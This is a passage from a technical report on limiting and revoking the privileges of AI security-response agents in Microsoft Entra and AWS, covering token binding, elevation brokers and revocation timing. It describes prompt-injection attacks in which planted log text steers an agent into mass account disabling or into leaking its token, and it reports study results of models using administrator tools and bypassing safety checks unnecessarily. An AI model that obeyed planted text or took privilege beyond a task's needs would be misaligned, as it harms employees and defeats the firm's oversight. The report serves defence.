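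Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The measure is strict, since a person might also switch to a more privileged tool after two failures. But an automated responder works on systems that an intruder may be disrupting, so it will probably encounter many errors.

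The results were often worse in infrastructure tasks, which include security operations. GPT-5.2 used excessive privileges in 14.3% of these tasks and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 46.4%. For most models, the most common problems were using administrator-level tools unnecessarily and bypassing safety checks. Models less often applied an action to more users or systems than the task required. This is mildly reassuring for a responder, because disabling too many accounts is an error of this kind.

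Yang and colleagues also tried to correct agents' excessive use of privileges. Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools helped, but less so once the tools started failing. General safety training didn't reliably help. After one type of safety training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of excessive privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the problem itself greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's rate, to 27% of tasks.

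These simulations used interchangeable tools, and real systems are more complicated. But nobody was trying to deceive the models. If some of them take more privilege than they need on an ordinary task, a firm shouldn't rely on an agent to limit its own privileges when an attacker supplies part of its input.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent is not "an inherently trusted decision-maker", so something else should judge each action it proposes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a short proof that the judge needs information from outside the model. In their proof, a model reads the same text and receives the same request in two cases. The text comes from an employee who has permission to take the action in the first case and from an attacker in the second. A fixed rule that looks only at the text and the request must give the same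 answer in both cases, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the employee. The rule needs a reliable record of who wrote the text to tell them apart.

Conflux keeps such a record. Before the agent takes an action, the system lists everyone whose information influenced that action and checks each person's permissions in the firm's existing access system. It allows the action only if all of them could have taken it themselves. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this prevents an agent from lending its authority to someone who lacks it, provided that the record of influence is accurate, every action is checked, and a few other conditions hold. Their tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents, involved only reading data, so the results don't show how well Conflux controls actions that change something.

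The rule would stop the attack through a planted log entry, because the attacker influenced the agent's decision and has no permission to disable accounts. It would also stop most genuine responses, because nearly every alert about an intruder contains something the intruder wrote, such as a web address, a file name or a command. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their rule can refuse legitimate tasks, and an automated responder is close to the worst case for it.

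A responder needs a looser rule that grants privileges based on facts an attacker can't easily fake. If the security software on a laptop reports known malware, the broker can read the laptop's identifier from the detection system and issue a token that only allows isolating that laptop. The decision doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. If a planted note tells the agent to disable a list of accounts because of failed sign-ins at the web portal, the broker finds no evidence that any of them are compromised and denies the request.

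The firm has to choose carefully which facts the rule relies on, because an attacker can easily produce some genuine log entries. A failed sign-in, for example, records whatever username the visitor typed. If the rule lets the agent disable any account named in the alert, an attacker can enter the usernames of all 2,000 employees on the sign-in page, and the agent will then be allowed to disable every account. A rule that requires a successful sign-in from an unfamiliar location is much harder to fool, because the attacker needs a working password for each account.

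Even good rules can fail against an attacker willing to do more work. When Enriquez imitated an intruder's behaviour in a small test network, Defender disabled all 18 accounts, though no language model had misread a log. Fixed rules also cover only situations that someone anticipated, so if an intruder uses a new method, the broker may refuse a response that the agent was right to request.

### Letting a person decide

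A person can consider things that no rule mentions, such as that the finance team is closing the accounts tonight and isolating its server would be expensive. Access packages allow for this judgment by letting a sponsor make the request and up to three stages of approvers review it. Human review takes time, and it works only if the person sees more than the agent's description of the incident.

A firm should also check that its approver is a person. Google Cloud lets administrators make service accounts and agent identities approvers for temporary access. A program that approves requests by fixed rules could be very useful, since it can answer within seconds at any hour. But an approving agent that reads the same log entry as the responder may well act on the same false note. Microsoft avoids this in PIM by not letting service principals approve requests.

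For most responders, it is probably best to let fixed rules handle the common cases, such as isolating a laptop with confirmed malware, and to send everything else to a person. The agent can propose an action in either case, but it doesn't decide how much privilege it receives.

### The power to grant privileges

A broker, the system that grants privileges, is a more valuable target than the agents that receive them. An attacker who controls an agent can use the privileges it has at that moment, while one who controls the broker can keep granting any privilege the broker can issue to any account the broker can reach.

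Compass Security's tests in May 2026 found that Entra let agents hold six dangerous permissions, all of which can be used to give out access. Five control who holds roles or privileged group memberships, and the sixth lets its holder add credentials to applications. Microsoft's January list blocks the two general permissions for managing roles, but it doesn't include the narrower ones for scheduling role assignments.

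One of these, *RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory*, lets software manage active role assignments throughout a company's directory. Compass Security's test agent used it to make an ordinary account a Global Administrator. Entra would have blocked the agent itself from becoming a Global Administrator, but it allowed the agent to promote another account. The agent's token was valid for only about ten minutes, but the assignment took about a second and had no end date. Short-lived credentials offer little protection here, because a thief needs to use the token only once and the new privilege remains after the token expires.

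Compass Security did this work in about two weeks and warned that Entra's behaviour may change. It also didn't consider Conditional Access, which might block some of a thief's sign-ins. Even with these limitations, the permission isn't safe to give to an agent that reads logs.

A role that can take over other accounts is nearly as dangerous. In *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, the identity-security firm Silverfort examined a role that Microsoft had created for managing AI agents and found that someone with this role could take over service principals unrelated to agents. If one of these was an organization's elevation broker, an intruder with the role could then grant privileges as the broker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Silverfort told Microsoft about the flaw on 1 March 2026 and that Microsoft fixed it on 9 April.

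A firm can reduce the danger by keeping the language model out of the broker. If the broker accepts only an alert number and an action from a fixed list, an attacker can't manipulate it by planting a note in a log. The firm should also limit what the broker can grant, which is fairly easy in AWS. If the broker can assume only the response role, an attacker who controls the broker can use that role but can't issue more powerful credentials.

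This is harder in Entra. A home-made workflow that assigns an agent a role for half an hour needs the same kind of scheduling permission that Compass Security used to create a Global Administrator. A firm that builds such a workflow should protect it as carefully as its most powerful administrator accounts. Access packages avoid this problem because an administrator sets their contents in advance and the agent can only request a package. Microsoft also blocks agents from getting the general permission to manage packages. For many firms, packages will be the safer choice in Entra, even though they are slow to approve and can't be tailored to a single incident.

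## What does binding a token to a certificate protect against?

An agent usually holds a bearer token, however it gets its privileges. Binding the token to a certificate protects strongly against theft, because a stolen copy is useless without the agent's private key. It doesn't protect against a manipulated agent, which has the key and uses it normally.

### How the binding works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard for certificate-bound tokens, RFC 8705, in 2020. It extends OAuth 2.0, the usual way programs obtain and use access tokens, and relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate that contains a public key and showing that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity this way.

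The certificate isn't secret, since the client presents it on every connection. The private key stays with the client, which uses it to sign data specific to each connection. A thief who records a signature can't reuse it on another connection, because the data to be signed will be different.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, set out the procedure. For an automated responder it would run as follows:

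1. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the identity platform, proves that it holds its private key and asks for a token.
2. The platform computes a hash of the agent's certificate, a short fingerprint that in practice no other certificate shares. It writes the hash into the token and signs the token.
3. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the security product with the same certificate and sends the token with its request.
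4. The security product takes the certificate from the connection, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request.

The contents of such a token might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub": "alert-responder",
  "nbf": 1796439600,
  "exp": 1796443200,
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "k3VbT9...Zr0Qw" }
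}
```

The first two fields name the issuer and the agent. The next two give the token's start and end times in seconds, here an hour apart. The "cnf" (confirmation) field holds the certificate's hash. Without that field, this would be a bearer token. A thief can't replace the hash because the change would invalidate the issuer's signature.

Suppose this token is valid from 3:00 to 4:00 a.m. At 3:10 the agent uses it to request that the security product isolate a laptop. The hashes match, so the product isolates the laptop. At 3:20 a thief who found the token in a debugging log tries to use it from another computer. A bearer token would work for the thief until 4:00, but this one won't. If the thief presents their own certificate, the hashes won't match. If they present a copy of the agent's certificate, they can't produce the signature, so the connection fails before they can send the token.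 If they present no certificate, the product has nothing to compare and should refuse the request.

### Where the check can fail

The protection depends on the receiving service asking the client for a certificate. Campbell and colleagues point out that the service has to know to ask before it sees any token, because TLS sets up the connection first. They expect many services to require mutual TLS for everything, or to put the protected functions at a separate address.

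A careless check can undo the binding. Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* includes sample code for firms whose own services will accept bound tokens. The code compares the certificate hash in the token with the hash of the caller's certificate, but only if the caller presents one. On a server that treats certificates as optional, a thief could therefore skip the comparison by presenting none. The sample also reads the token's contents without verifying the issuer's signature. A firm would need to fix both problems before using this code in an elevation broker.

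The agent may also get a bearer token without anyone noticing. RFC 8705 lets the identity platform either return an error or issue an unbound token when a client registered for bound tokens connects without mutual TLS. Microsoft's library uses bearer tokens unless the developer selects binding. A firm can check by looking for the "cnf" field in its agent's tokens, then copying one to a second machine and trying to use it there.

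### Signing each request instead

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9449, moves the proof from the connection to the request. The agent creates a key pair and attaches to every request a short signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier. According to Thales' *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the statement also includes a hash of the access token when the client uses one, and some clients must add a value the server has just supplied. The token's "cnf" field holds a hash of the agent's public key.

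DPoP suits services that sit behind a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over several servers. The load balancer often ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the service, which then can't see the client's certificate unless the load balancer passes it on. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, explains that a DPoP proof still reaches the service because it travels inside the request. However, the client must create a new signature for each request, and the service must do more checking.

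A thief who captures a whole DPoP request gets the token and one proof. The proof works only briefly and only for the same HTTP method and URL, and a server that records proof identifiers will reject it the second time. However, the proof doesn't cover the request body, so it can't show whether someone altered it.

A more recent proposal, the IETF's *TLS-Session-Bound-Tokens* (2026), combines the two approaches. The client signs a statement containing the token's hash and a value unique to the current TLS connection. The draft is mainly for chains of services that exchange one token for another, where each exchange creates a new token that could be stolen. It still relies on the client's private key, so a thief who had copied the key could presumably open a connection and sign a valid statement for it.

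### Certificates that expire and tokens that expire

All these methods require the agent to have a key already. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running programs, covers how a program gets its certificate. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, a helper on each machine checks facts about the program, such as the user account or container it runs in, and gives it a certificate and private key. The certificates last an hour by default, and the helper renews them automatically. The firm doesn't have to store a long-lived secret with the agent, although the helper needs its own identity.

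A SPIFFE certificate identifies the calling program, while an access token also carries permissions. The two work together fairly easily because SPIFFE writes the program's name into the certificate as a URI, and RFC 8705 allows an identity platform to recognise a client by its URI. An agent that renews its certificate under the same name doesn't need to be registered again.

The certificate's and token's expiry times limit different things. Suppose a thief copies a token valid for an hour and a private key whose certificate is valid for a day. When the token expires, the thief can use the key to get another, and can keep doing so until the certificate expires. A shorter certificate life would stop the renewals sooner. Now suppose the certificate lasts an hour and the token lasts a day. If the receiving service compares hashes without checking the certificate's expiry date, the thief can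 use the token all day.

Ping Identity's *Certificate-bound proof-of-possession* notes that existing tokens stop working when the client changes its certificate. This includes renewal with the same key, because the new certificate has a new hash. An agent that switches to a new certificate every hour therefore needs a new token every hour, whatever the token's own expiry time. Fetching one takes only a moment, but the agent's software has to recognise that the old token has been refused and request a new one, preferably not during an incident.

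Microsoft's design for managed identities keeps the certificate and the token separate. *MSI v2* (gladjohn, 2026), a code proposal on GitHub for Microsoft's Python sign-in library, lists the steps on an Azure virtual machine. Windows first creates a private key in protected storage, and Azure's attestation service issues a signed statement about the key. The program then sends this statement with a certificate request to the machine's metadata service, a local address through which Azure supplies identities. The metadata service returns a certificate, which the program uses over mutual TLS to obtain a bound token from Entra. The proposed library reuses a certificate only if it has at least 24 hours left before it expires. Microsoft recommends that tokens last about an hour, so a program can obtain many tokens with one certificate.

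### What Microsoft offers now

Microsoft has moved token binding from internal testing to released code within a year, but it hasn't clearly said that the feature is ready for every customer. In November 2025, *Document mTLS PoP usage in MSAL* (gladjohn, 2025) provided draft instructions for managed identities and for applications that sign in with certificates, all labelled as an internal preview. By spring 2026, Microsoft described binding for applications as a private preview, open only to some clients. The preview covered tokens that an application gets for itself, but excluded the delegated tokens that assistive agents use.

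The code for managed identities then left preview. NuGet's *Microsoft.Identity.Client.KeyAttestation 4.88.0*, a listing for the package that supports the attestation step, shows the first version without a preview label on 4 June 2026. Version 4.87.0, from July, had more than 2.3 million downloads, but other Microsoft packages include this package automatically, so downloads are a poor measure of how many firms use bound tokens. At the end of June, Microsoft's toolkit for Azure programs added an experimental setting to turn binding off, according to NewReleases' *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-net Azure.Core_1.60.0* (2026). The setting suggests that the toolkit now binds managed identity tokens by default on machines that meet the requirements.

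The best protection comes from a non-exportable key, which a program can use but can't copy. The key may be in a TPM (a security chip) or in KeyGuard, which uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep it out of the main operating system's reach. *MSI v2 mTLS PoP* (gladjohn, 2026), a design note from April, says such keys work only with Windows' own TLS software. Microsoft had delivered the feature for .NET, its programming platform, but had only trial versions for Python. In May a colleague wrote that the Python proposal wasn't ready for review. Many AI agents are Python programs that run on Linux, so a typical agent probably couldn't use this protection when the note appeared.

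Machines that can run the .NET version also differ in the strongest binding they support. A June 2026 code change on GitHub sorts them into three groups: those that support an attested KeyGuard key, those that support only an ordinary software key, and those that support neither, where the program gets a bearer token. The same agent may therefore have quite different protection on two of a firm's servers.

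Agent identities may not be able to get a bound token. Their blueprints sign in for them through a federated credential, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Microsoft's binding instructions cover applications that hold a certificate and don't mention this arrangement. The November draft included plans for a section on federated credentials, so support may follow. For now, a firm may have to choose between an agent identity, which the PIM preview requires, and an ordinary application or managed identity, which can get a bound token.

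Microsoft's Token Protection feature is a session control, and Microsoft says session controls do not apply to agent identities. *Token Protection* (2026) describes the feature as a Conditional Access control for people on registered devices. It covers services such as Exchange Online and Teams, with a preview for some web applications that manage Azure.

Binding a token helps only if the receiving service supports it. Microsoft Graph, through which a responder disables accounts, accepted an older kind of bound token by 2024, and gladjohn's examples use Graph to demonstrate the new kind. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* describes the older kind, in which the client signs each request, as in DPoP. It was experimental for applications, and Microsoft offered no ready-made way for customers' own services to check it. Microsoft has since added a DPoP package to its token library,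 according to release notes on Ecosyste.ms, which should make such checks easier for firms that build their own brokers. These sources don't establish whether the separate Defender interface for isolating machines accepts bound tokens, so a firm should test each security product before relying on binding there.

### An attacker beside the agent

| What the attacker does | Bearer token | Bound token, copyable key | Bound token, non-exportable key |
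|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the token from a log | Can use it anywhere until it expires | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| Copies the agent's files and memory | Can use the token anywhere until it expires | Can use the token anywhere and request more | Can't use the token elsewhere |
| Runs code on the agent's server | Can act as the agent | Can act as the agent | Can act as the agent from that server |
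| Plants text in a log that the agent reads | May steer the agent | May steer the agent | May steer the agent |

An attacker who can run code on the agent's server doesn't need to copy the key. If the attacker's program runs under the same user account as the agent, it can have Windows sign with the key. Running the agent under a separate account may not help much on an Azure virtual machine, because the metadata service normally accepts requests from any program on the machine. The attacker's program could probably create its own key and obtain a certificate for the agent's managed identity.

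With a non-exportable key, the attacker still has to send every request through the agent's server, so the firm can cut off the attacker by isolating that machine. The attacker could copy a bearer token and continue from elsewhere.

That advantage disappears if the attacker can request a bearer token. The opt-out setting in Microsoft's toolkit implies that Azure still issues unbound tokens to managed identities that don't request binding. In 2024, Microsoft showed Graph responding to an unauthenticated request by indicating that it would accept either kind of token. An intruder on the server could therefore get a bearer token and use it elsewhere. To prevent this, the identity platform or the receiving service would have to refuse unbound tokens for the agent's account. Until a firm can enforce such a rule, binding protects only the tokens for which the agent's software requests it, and the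 account remains open to this attack.

An attacker can also steal a token by planting text that the agent reads. Some responders can run commands, and several models in the LogJack tests ran a planted command word for word. Such a command could make the agent send its token to an outside address. Binding helps if the command only steals the token, because the token won't work without the agent's private key. But if the agent can read its key file, the command can send that too. This is a good reason to use a non-exportable key, or to keep the key and the token in a separate program that the agent's commands can't reach.

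### A manipulated agent with a valid key

Binding does not stop the attack through the planted log entry, because the attacker does not need to steal the token. Once the false note has persuaded the agent, the agent's software opens a mutual TLS connection, signs with the agent's private key and sends the agent's token. The service finds that the hashes match and disables the first account, then does the same for each account that follows.

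DPoP would not change the result. The agent's software would sign a separate proof for each of the 2,000 requests, and every proof would be valid. A SPIFFE certificate would not change it either, because the helper would correctly confirm that the agent is the program it claims to be. Moving the key into a security chip makes it harder to copy, but the chip signs whatever the agent's software submits. All of these measures help establish who is calling, and in this attack the calls come from the legitimate agent.

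Binding can make the attack easier to investigate. If the firm's logs show that the requests came with bound tokens and the key was non-exportable, investigators can largely rule out a copied token. They can then check the agent's server for an intruder and review what the agent had been reading.

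## How quickly can an agent's access be taken back?

A firm that finds that an agent has been manipulated, or that a thief is using its credentials, will want to withdraw the agent's access immediately. In Microsoft's cloud, the revocation delay (the time between the decision to withdraw access and the first refused request) can be a few seconds, about an hour or, in the worst case, more than a day. The delay depends mainly on how the receiving service checks tokens, but also on what the firm withdraws, because removing an agent's role can take much longer to work than disabling its account.

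### Why a token outlives its account

Suppose a responder signs in to Entra at 3:00 a.m. and gets an access token. When it sends the token to a service with a request, the service checks the signature against Entra's public key and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself, so it doesn't contact Entra. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security firm ERNW, explains that disabling an account stops Entra from issuing new tokens, but the service can go on accepting the old one until it expires. Entra's default tokens last 60 to 90 minutes, so if an administrator disables the account at 3:05, the responder can keep its access for almost that long.

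Administrators can also revoke a user's sessions, which cancels refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that the user's programs exchange for new access tokens. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that the access tokens themselves can't be revoked. An agent that signs in as an application normally has no refresh token, because it can present its own secret or certificate again. The firm has to disable the agent's account or remove that credential to stop it from getting new tokens.

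Some services check more than the token. Bader (2022), in *Continuous access evaluation*, used ordinary tokens to query Microsoft Graph every five seconds. Graph refused the token within about a minute and a half after Bader disabled the user's account, but it still accepted the token 15 minutes after a password change. Graph apparently checks whether an account is enabled, even when the token is still valid. Bader ran each test once, and other services may not make the same check.

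Some applications create their own session after a user signs in through Entra. Microsoft says Entra can't directly revoke that session, so the firm has to end it in the application. A security product that gives an agent its own access key raises the same problem.

### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. Microsoft lets firms set the lifetime of access tokens from ten minutes to a day. *Using configurable token lifetimes in Microsoft Entra ID, .NET and Microsoft Graph* (damienbod, 2026) reports that the setting was generally available by May 2026 and applies it to both an application and a user. A firm can also set the lifetime for one service principal, so it could give its responder ten-minute tokens without changing the lifetime of other tokens.

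Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes as a general fix but gave up on them after finding that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Each time a token expires, the program has to get a new one from Entra, which adds work and another chance of failure. A thief can still do a lot with a stolen token in ten minutes.

The objection is weaker for a single agent. Shortening tokens from 60 minutes to ten raises token requests from 24 to 144 a day for each service the agent uses, which is trivial. Reliability still matters, because if the agent can't reach Entra for 15 minutes during an attack, a ten-minute token will expire, while an hour-long one would probably last.

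A shorter lifetime also doesn't stop a manipulated agent until Entra refuses to renew its token.

### Asking the issuer every time

OAuth's standard introspection method lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still valid. If the service checks on every request, revocation takes effect at the next one. Entra doesn't support introspection. According to Insinuator, Microsoft considers the extra call to the issuer too much overhead at its scale.

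Entra doesn't support OAuth's revocation endpoint either. That endpoint lets a program tell the issuer to cancel a token, but it wouldn't help here because the services never check tokens with the issuer. Another proposal, which would have let services download a regularly updated list of revoked tokens, expired as a draft without becoming a standard.

A firm that builds its own elevation broker can realistically check every request, because a responder makes few requests compared with the number Entra handles. If the broker sends the isolation requests itself and never gives the agent a token, the firm can cut the agent off by changing one rule in the broker.

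### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft instead chose to have Entra notify services when something happens to an account. This is continuous access evaluation (CAE), which Microsoft released in preview in 2020 and made generally available in January 2022. It works as follows:

1. The client asks Entra for a token and declares that it can handle a refusal before the token expires.
2. Entra issues a token containing a marker for that ability. The token may last up to 28 hours.
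3. An administrator disables the account, and Entra sends a notice to the services that subscribe to such events.
4. The client sends its token to one of these services. The service finds the notice, refuses the request and tells the client to get a new token.
5. The client returns to Entra, which checks the account again and refuses.

Bader inferred that the service compares the time Entra issued the token with the time of the event. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) supports this with an error message from Graph, "TokenIssuedBeforeRevocationTimestamp". The comparison lets a legitimate user sign in again and continue with a newer token.

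Five events trigger a notice for a human user: someone disables or deletes the account, someone changes or resets its password, an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for it, an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens, or Entra rates the user as high risk. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Services can also keep a copy of the firm's network location rules and immediately refuse a token that arrives from the wrong network. This check stops a thief who uses a copied token from another network, but not a manipulated agent.

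The first step makes CAE optional for the client. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens, even when the service supported CAE. A thief with the agent's underlying secret can deliberately request an ordinary token, which these notices may not stop.

### What ERNW measured

ERNW first tested how many services support CAE. Its researcher used five of Microsoft's client programs to request tokens for Microsoft's own services, then looked for the CAE marker in each token. Entra issued tokens for 780 services. Forty were encrypted and unreadable, and 33 of the other 740 (about 4.5%) had the marker.

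Microsoft's main documentation names only four of the 33: Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Graph. The others include Azure DevOps, a service for software teams. *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced its support for CAE. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which programs use to manage servers and other Azure resources, or in Intune, which manages company devices. Defender for Endpoint's separate interface for isolating machines isn't among the 33 either. An agent that disables accounts through Graph could therefore lose that ability quickly but still be able to isolate machines.

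ERNW then measured how quickly the four documented services refused a token. It used one test user and eight events, and tested each combination of event and service three times. A script tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. The table gives the shortest and longest delays for six of the events, in minutes and seconds.

| Event | Graph | Exchange Online | SharePoint Online | Teams |
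|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 0:10–0:20 | 0:40–1:30 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–1:30 |
| Administrator disables the account | 0:20–2:00 | 1:50–5:10 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20 |
| Administrator resets the password | 1:20–4:50 | 4:10–5:10 | 0:30–0:40 | 0:20–1:30 |
| Administrator revokes refresh tokens | 0:50–5:00 | 2:50–5:00 | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:20 |
| Entra rates the user as high risk | 2:40–5:00 | 2:50–5:20 | 2:20–3:30 | 2:10–2:40 |
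| Token arrives from a blocked network | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 |

Three runs show that the delays vary, but not how long they can get. Many of the delays at Graph and Exchange were close to five minutes, which ERNW attributes to some systematic internal process. A service that collects notices on a schedule would produce that pattern.

Some tokens worked again briefly after a service had refused them, so one refused request doesn't prove that an agent has lost access. ERNW suspects that servers behind the same load balancer received the update at different times. If Entra already rated the user as high risk, a second rating hadn't revoked the token after 20 minutes.

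The behaviour may also change over time. In 2022, Bader found that a Conditional Access policy requiring multifactor authentication revoked the token, while the older per-user setting didn't. ERNW found the opposite in 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) points out that Microsoft wants customers to use the Conditional Access policy.

CAE also makes some tokens last much longer. Seven of the 33 services issued tokens with extended lifetimes of up to 26.9 hours, and Graph's lasted about 24 hours. Microsoft argues that expiry matters less once a service can refuse a token early. ERNW objects that too few events trigger a refusal, so an undetected thief can use a stolen token for a day instead of about an hour.

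For human users, a firm can bring the token lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access. But sign-in frequency is another session control, so it doesn't apply to agent identities. The firm can't combine CAE with ten-minute tokens either, because Microsoft ignores the token lifetime setting for clients that use CAE.

### The rules for non-human identities

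All of ERNW's tests used tokens issued to users. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* sets narrower rules for applications. CAE covers only their requests to Graph, and it doesn't cover managed identities at all. Three events can trigger it:

- someone disables the service principal
- someone deletes the service principal
- Entra rates the service principal as high risk.

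Replacing the agent's secret may not end a thief's access immediately. If the thief has already used the stolen secret to get a token, the thief can probably still use that token until it expires.

An administrator can trigger the third event manually. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* describes a command that marks a service principal as compromised. A Conditional Access policy can then block that principal from getting new tokens. But according to EntraDiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, these policies apply only to single-tenant service principals registered in the firm's own directory. They don't cover a responder that a vendor supplies to many customers through one shared application.

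There is little independent evidence that CAE works for applications. Neither ERNW nor Bader timed revocation for a service principal. Michev, in *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, couldn't get a CAE token for an application acting on its own behalf. After Michev deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, Microsoft's tool for trying out requests, a token that a user had obtained through the tool kept working for almost a day. Microsoft published a newer account of instant revocation for service principals in August 2026, so it may have fixed one or both problems.

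A firm can measure how quickly it can take back an agent's access by disabling the agent's account at a quiet hour and timing how long its requests keep working. Entra's sign-in logs record whether the agent received a CAE token. The test is especially worthwhile for agent identities because Microsoft's rules for applications don't mention them.

### What happens to a token when an elevation ends

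Removing a role isn't a documented trigger for users or applications. ERNW recommends that Microsoft add it as one, but didn't test what currently happens when a role is removed. The effect on a token the agent already holds depends on where the service checks the agent's permissions.

Entra writes some permissions into a token when issuing it, and later changes to those permissions don't alter the token. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, a change to an identity's group memberships or application-defined roles takes effect only when the identity gets a new token.

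An agent can keep a privilege after its elevation window closes if it holds a token that hasn't expired. If the elevation lasts *E* minutes and a token lasts *L* minutes, an agent that gets a token just before the window closes can have the privilege for almost *E* + *L* minutes. PIM's shortest assignment is five minutes, which can become almost 65 with a 60-minute token or almost 15 with a ten-minute token. With a 28-hour token, the agent can keep the privilege into the following day. An elevation broker can prevent this by making each token expire no later than the elevation.

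Other services use the token only to identify the caller, and look up the caller's current permissions at each request. Roles assigned directly to an identity in Azure work roughly this way, but adding or removing a role can take up to ten minutes to have an effect, according to a Microsoft employee's answer to Lukianov (2024), *How long takes to update all Azure components...*, on Microsoft's forum.

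It is less clear how Graph treats an Entra role that expires, because some applications cache the old authorization after PIM removes the assignment. A firm can test this too, by giving the agent a new token just before its role expires and checking what the agent can still do afterward.

### Caches delay grants as well as removals

An agent that gets a role at 3:00 a.m. may still be using a token from 2:50 that doesn't include it. Most agents can discard the old token and request another, but an agent with a managed identity can't, because Azure caches its tokens for around 24 hours and offers no way to refresh them early. Microsoft says a change to the identity's groups or roles may not take effect for several hours. Newer Microsoft instructions give the same 24-hour figure.

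Azure's token caching can make a short elevation useless or far too long. Suppose a workflow adds a responder's managed identity to a privileged group at 3:00 and removes it at 3:30. If Azure cached the identity's token at 1:00, the responder has no extra privileges during the incident. If the old token expires at 3:10, the next one includes the group membership, and the responder may keep the privilege for most of the following day. Microsoft recommends assigning permissions directly to the identity when changes have to take effect quickly.

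Changes to human users' groups can also be slow to take effect. Microsoft says they may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint, and it advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions if the change is urgent.

Restoring access also takes time. After someone re-enables a disabled user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept the account again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. ERNW also found that Entra issued new tokens immediately, but services rejected them for at least 15 minutes. If a manipulated agent disables 2,000 accounts and an administrator re-enables them a minute later, many employees could still be without email for more than half an hour.

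### Cutting off sessions in AWS

AWS can't revoke its temporary credentials before they expire. But according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS evaluates the credentials' permissions each time a program uses them. A firm can therefore remove all of those permissions while the credentials are still valid.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this for every current session of a role. It attaches a policy to the role that denies all actions to sessions created before a certain time. The central part looks like this:

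```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T03:12:30Z" }
}
```

AWS sets the cutoff time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that begin while the new policy is spreading. Policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect everywhere, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

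The revocation policy doesn't stop the agent from assuming the role again. A manipulated agent whose requests start to fail can get new, working credentials a minute later. The firm should therefore remove the agent from the role's trust policy before revoking the sessions. The trust policy may also take a few minutes to update, so it makes sense to revoke the sessions a second time, which moves the cut-off forward.

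Revoking sessions also interrupts every other program that uses the role. To stop just one agent, the firm can deny its session name or its "source identity", a label that AWS attaches when the agent assumes the role. The source identity is more dependable because it can't change once the session has started and it carries over if the agent uses the role to assume another, whereas the session name can change at that point. The firm has to require these labels before an incident, since it can't add them to a running session.

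### One agent under three arrangements

Suppose a responder runs as an ordinary application with permission to disable accounts. It gets a token at 3:00 a.m., reads a planted note at 3:05 and starts disabling accounts. An analyst notices at 3:12. The table compares the effects of disabling the agent's service principal and of only removing its role. In every row the token carries the permission, and in the first two rows the service checks nothing else.

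| Arrangement | Analyst disables the service principal | Analyst only removes the role |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Access ends at 4:00 | Access ends at 4:00 |
| 10-minute token, last renewed at 3:10 | Access ends at 3:20 | Access ends at 3:20 |
| CAE with a 28-hour token | Access ends between 3:12 and 3:14 at the speeds ERNW measured on Graph, or by 3:27 at Microsoft's stated limit | Access may last until 7:00 the next morning |

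CAE is the fastest arrangement if the analyst disables the service principal, provided it works as quickly for applications as it did for ERNW's test user. But it may be the slowest if the analyst only removes the role. Most elevations end by expiring on schedule, which has the same effect as removing the role. Ten-minute tokens are therefore probably safer for an agent that gets its privileges only during incidents.

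The real delays could be shorter. Graph may refuse an ordinary token soon after the account is disabled, as it did in Bader's test. If the service looks up an Azure role at each request, removing the role at 3:12 should take effect by about 3:22, whatever the token's lifetime. In every case, accounts the agent has already disabled stay disabled until someone restores them.

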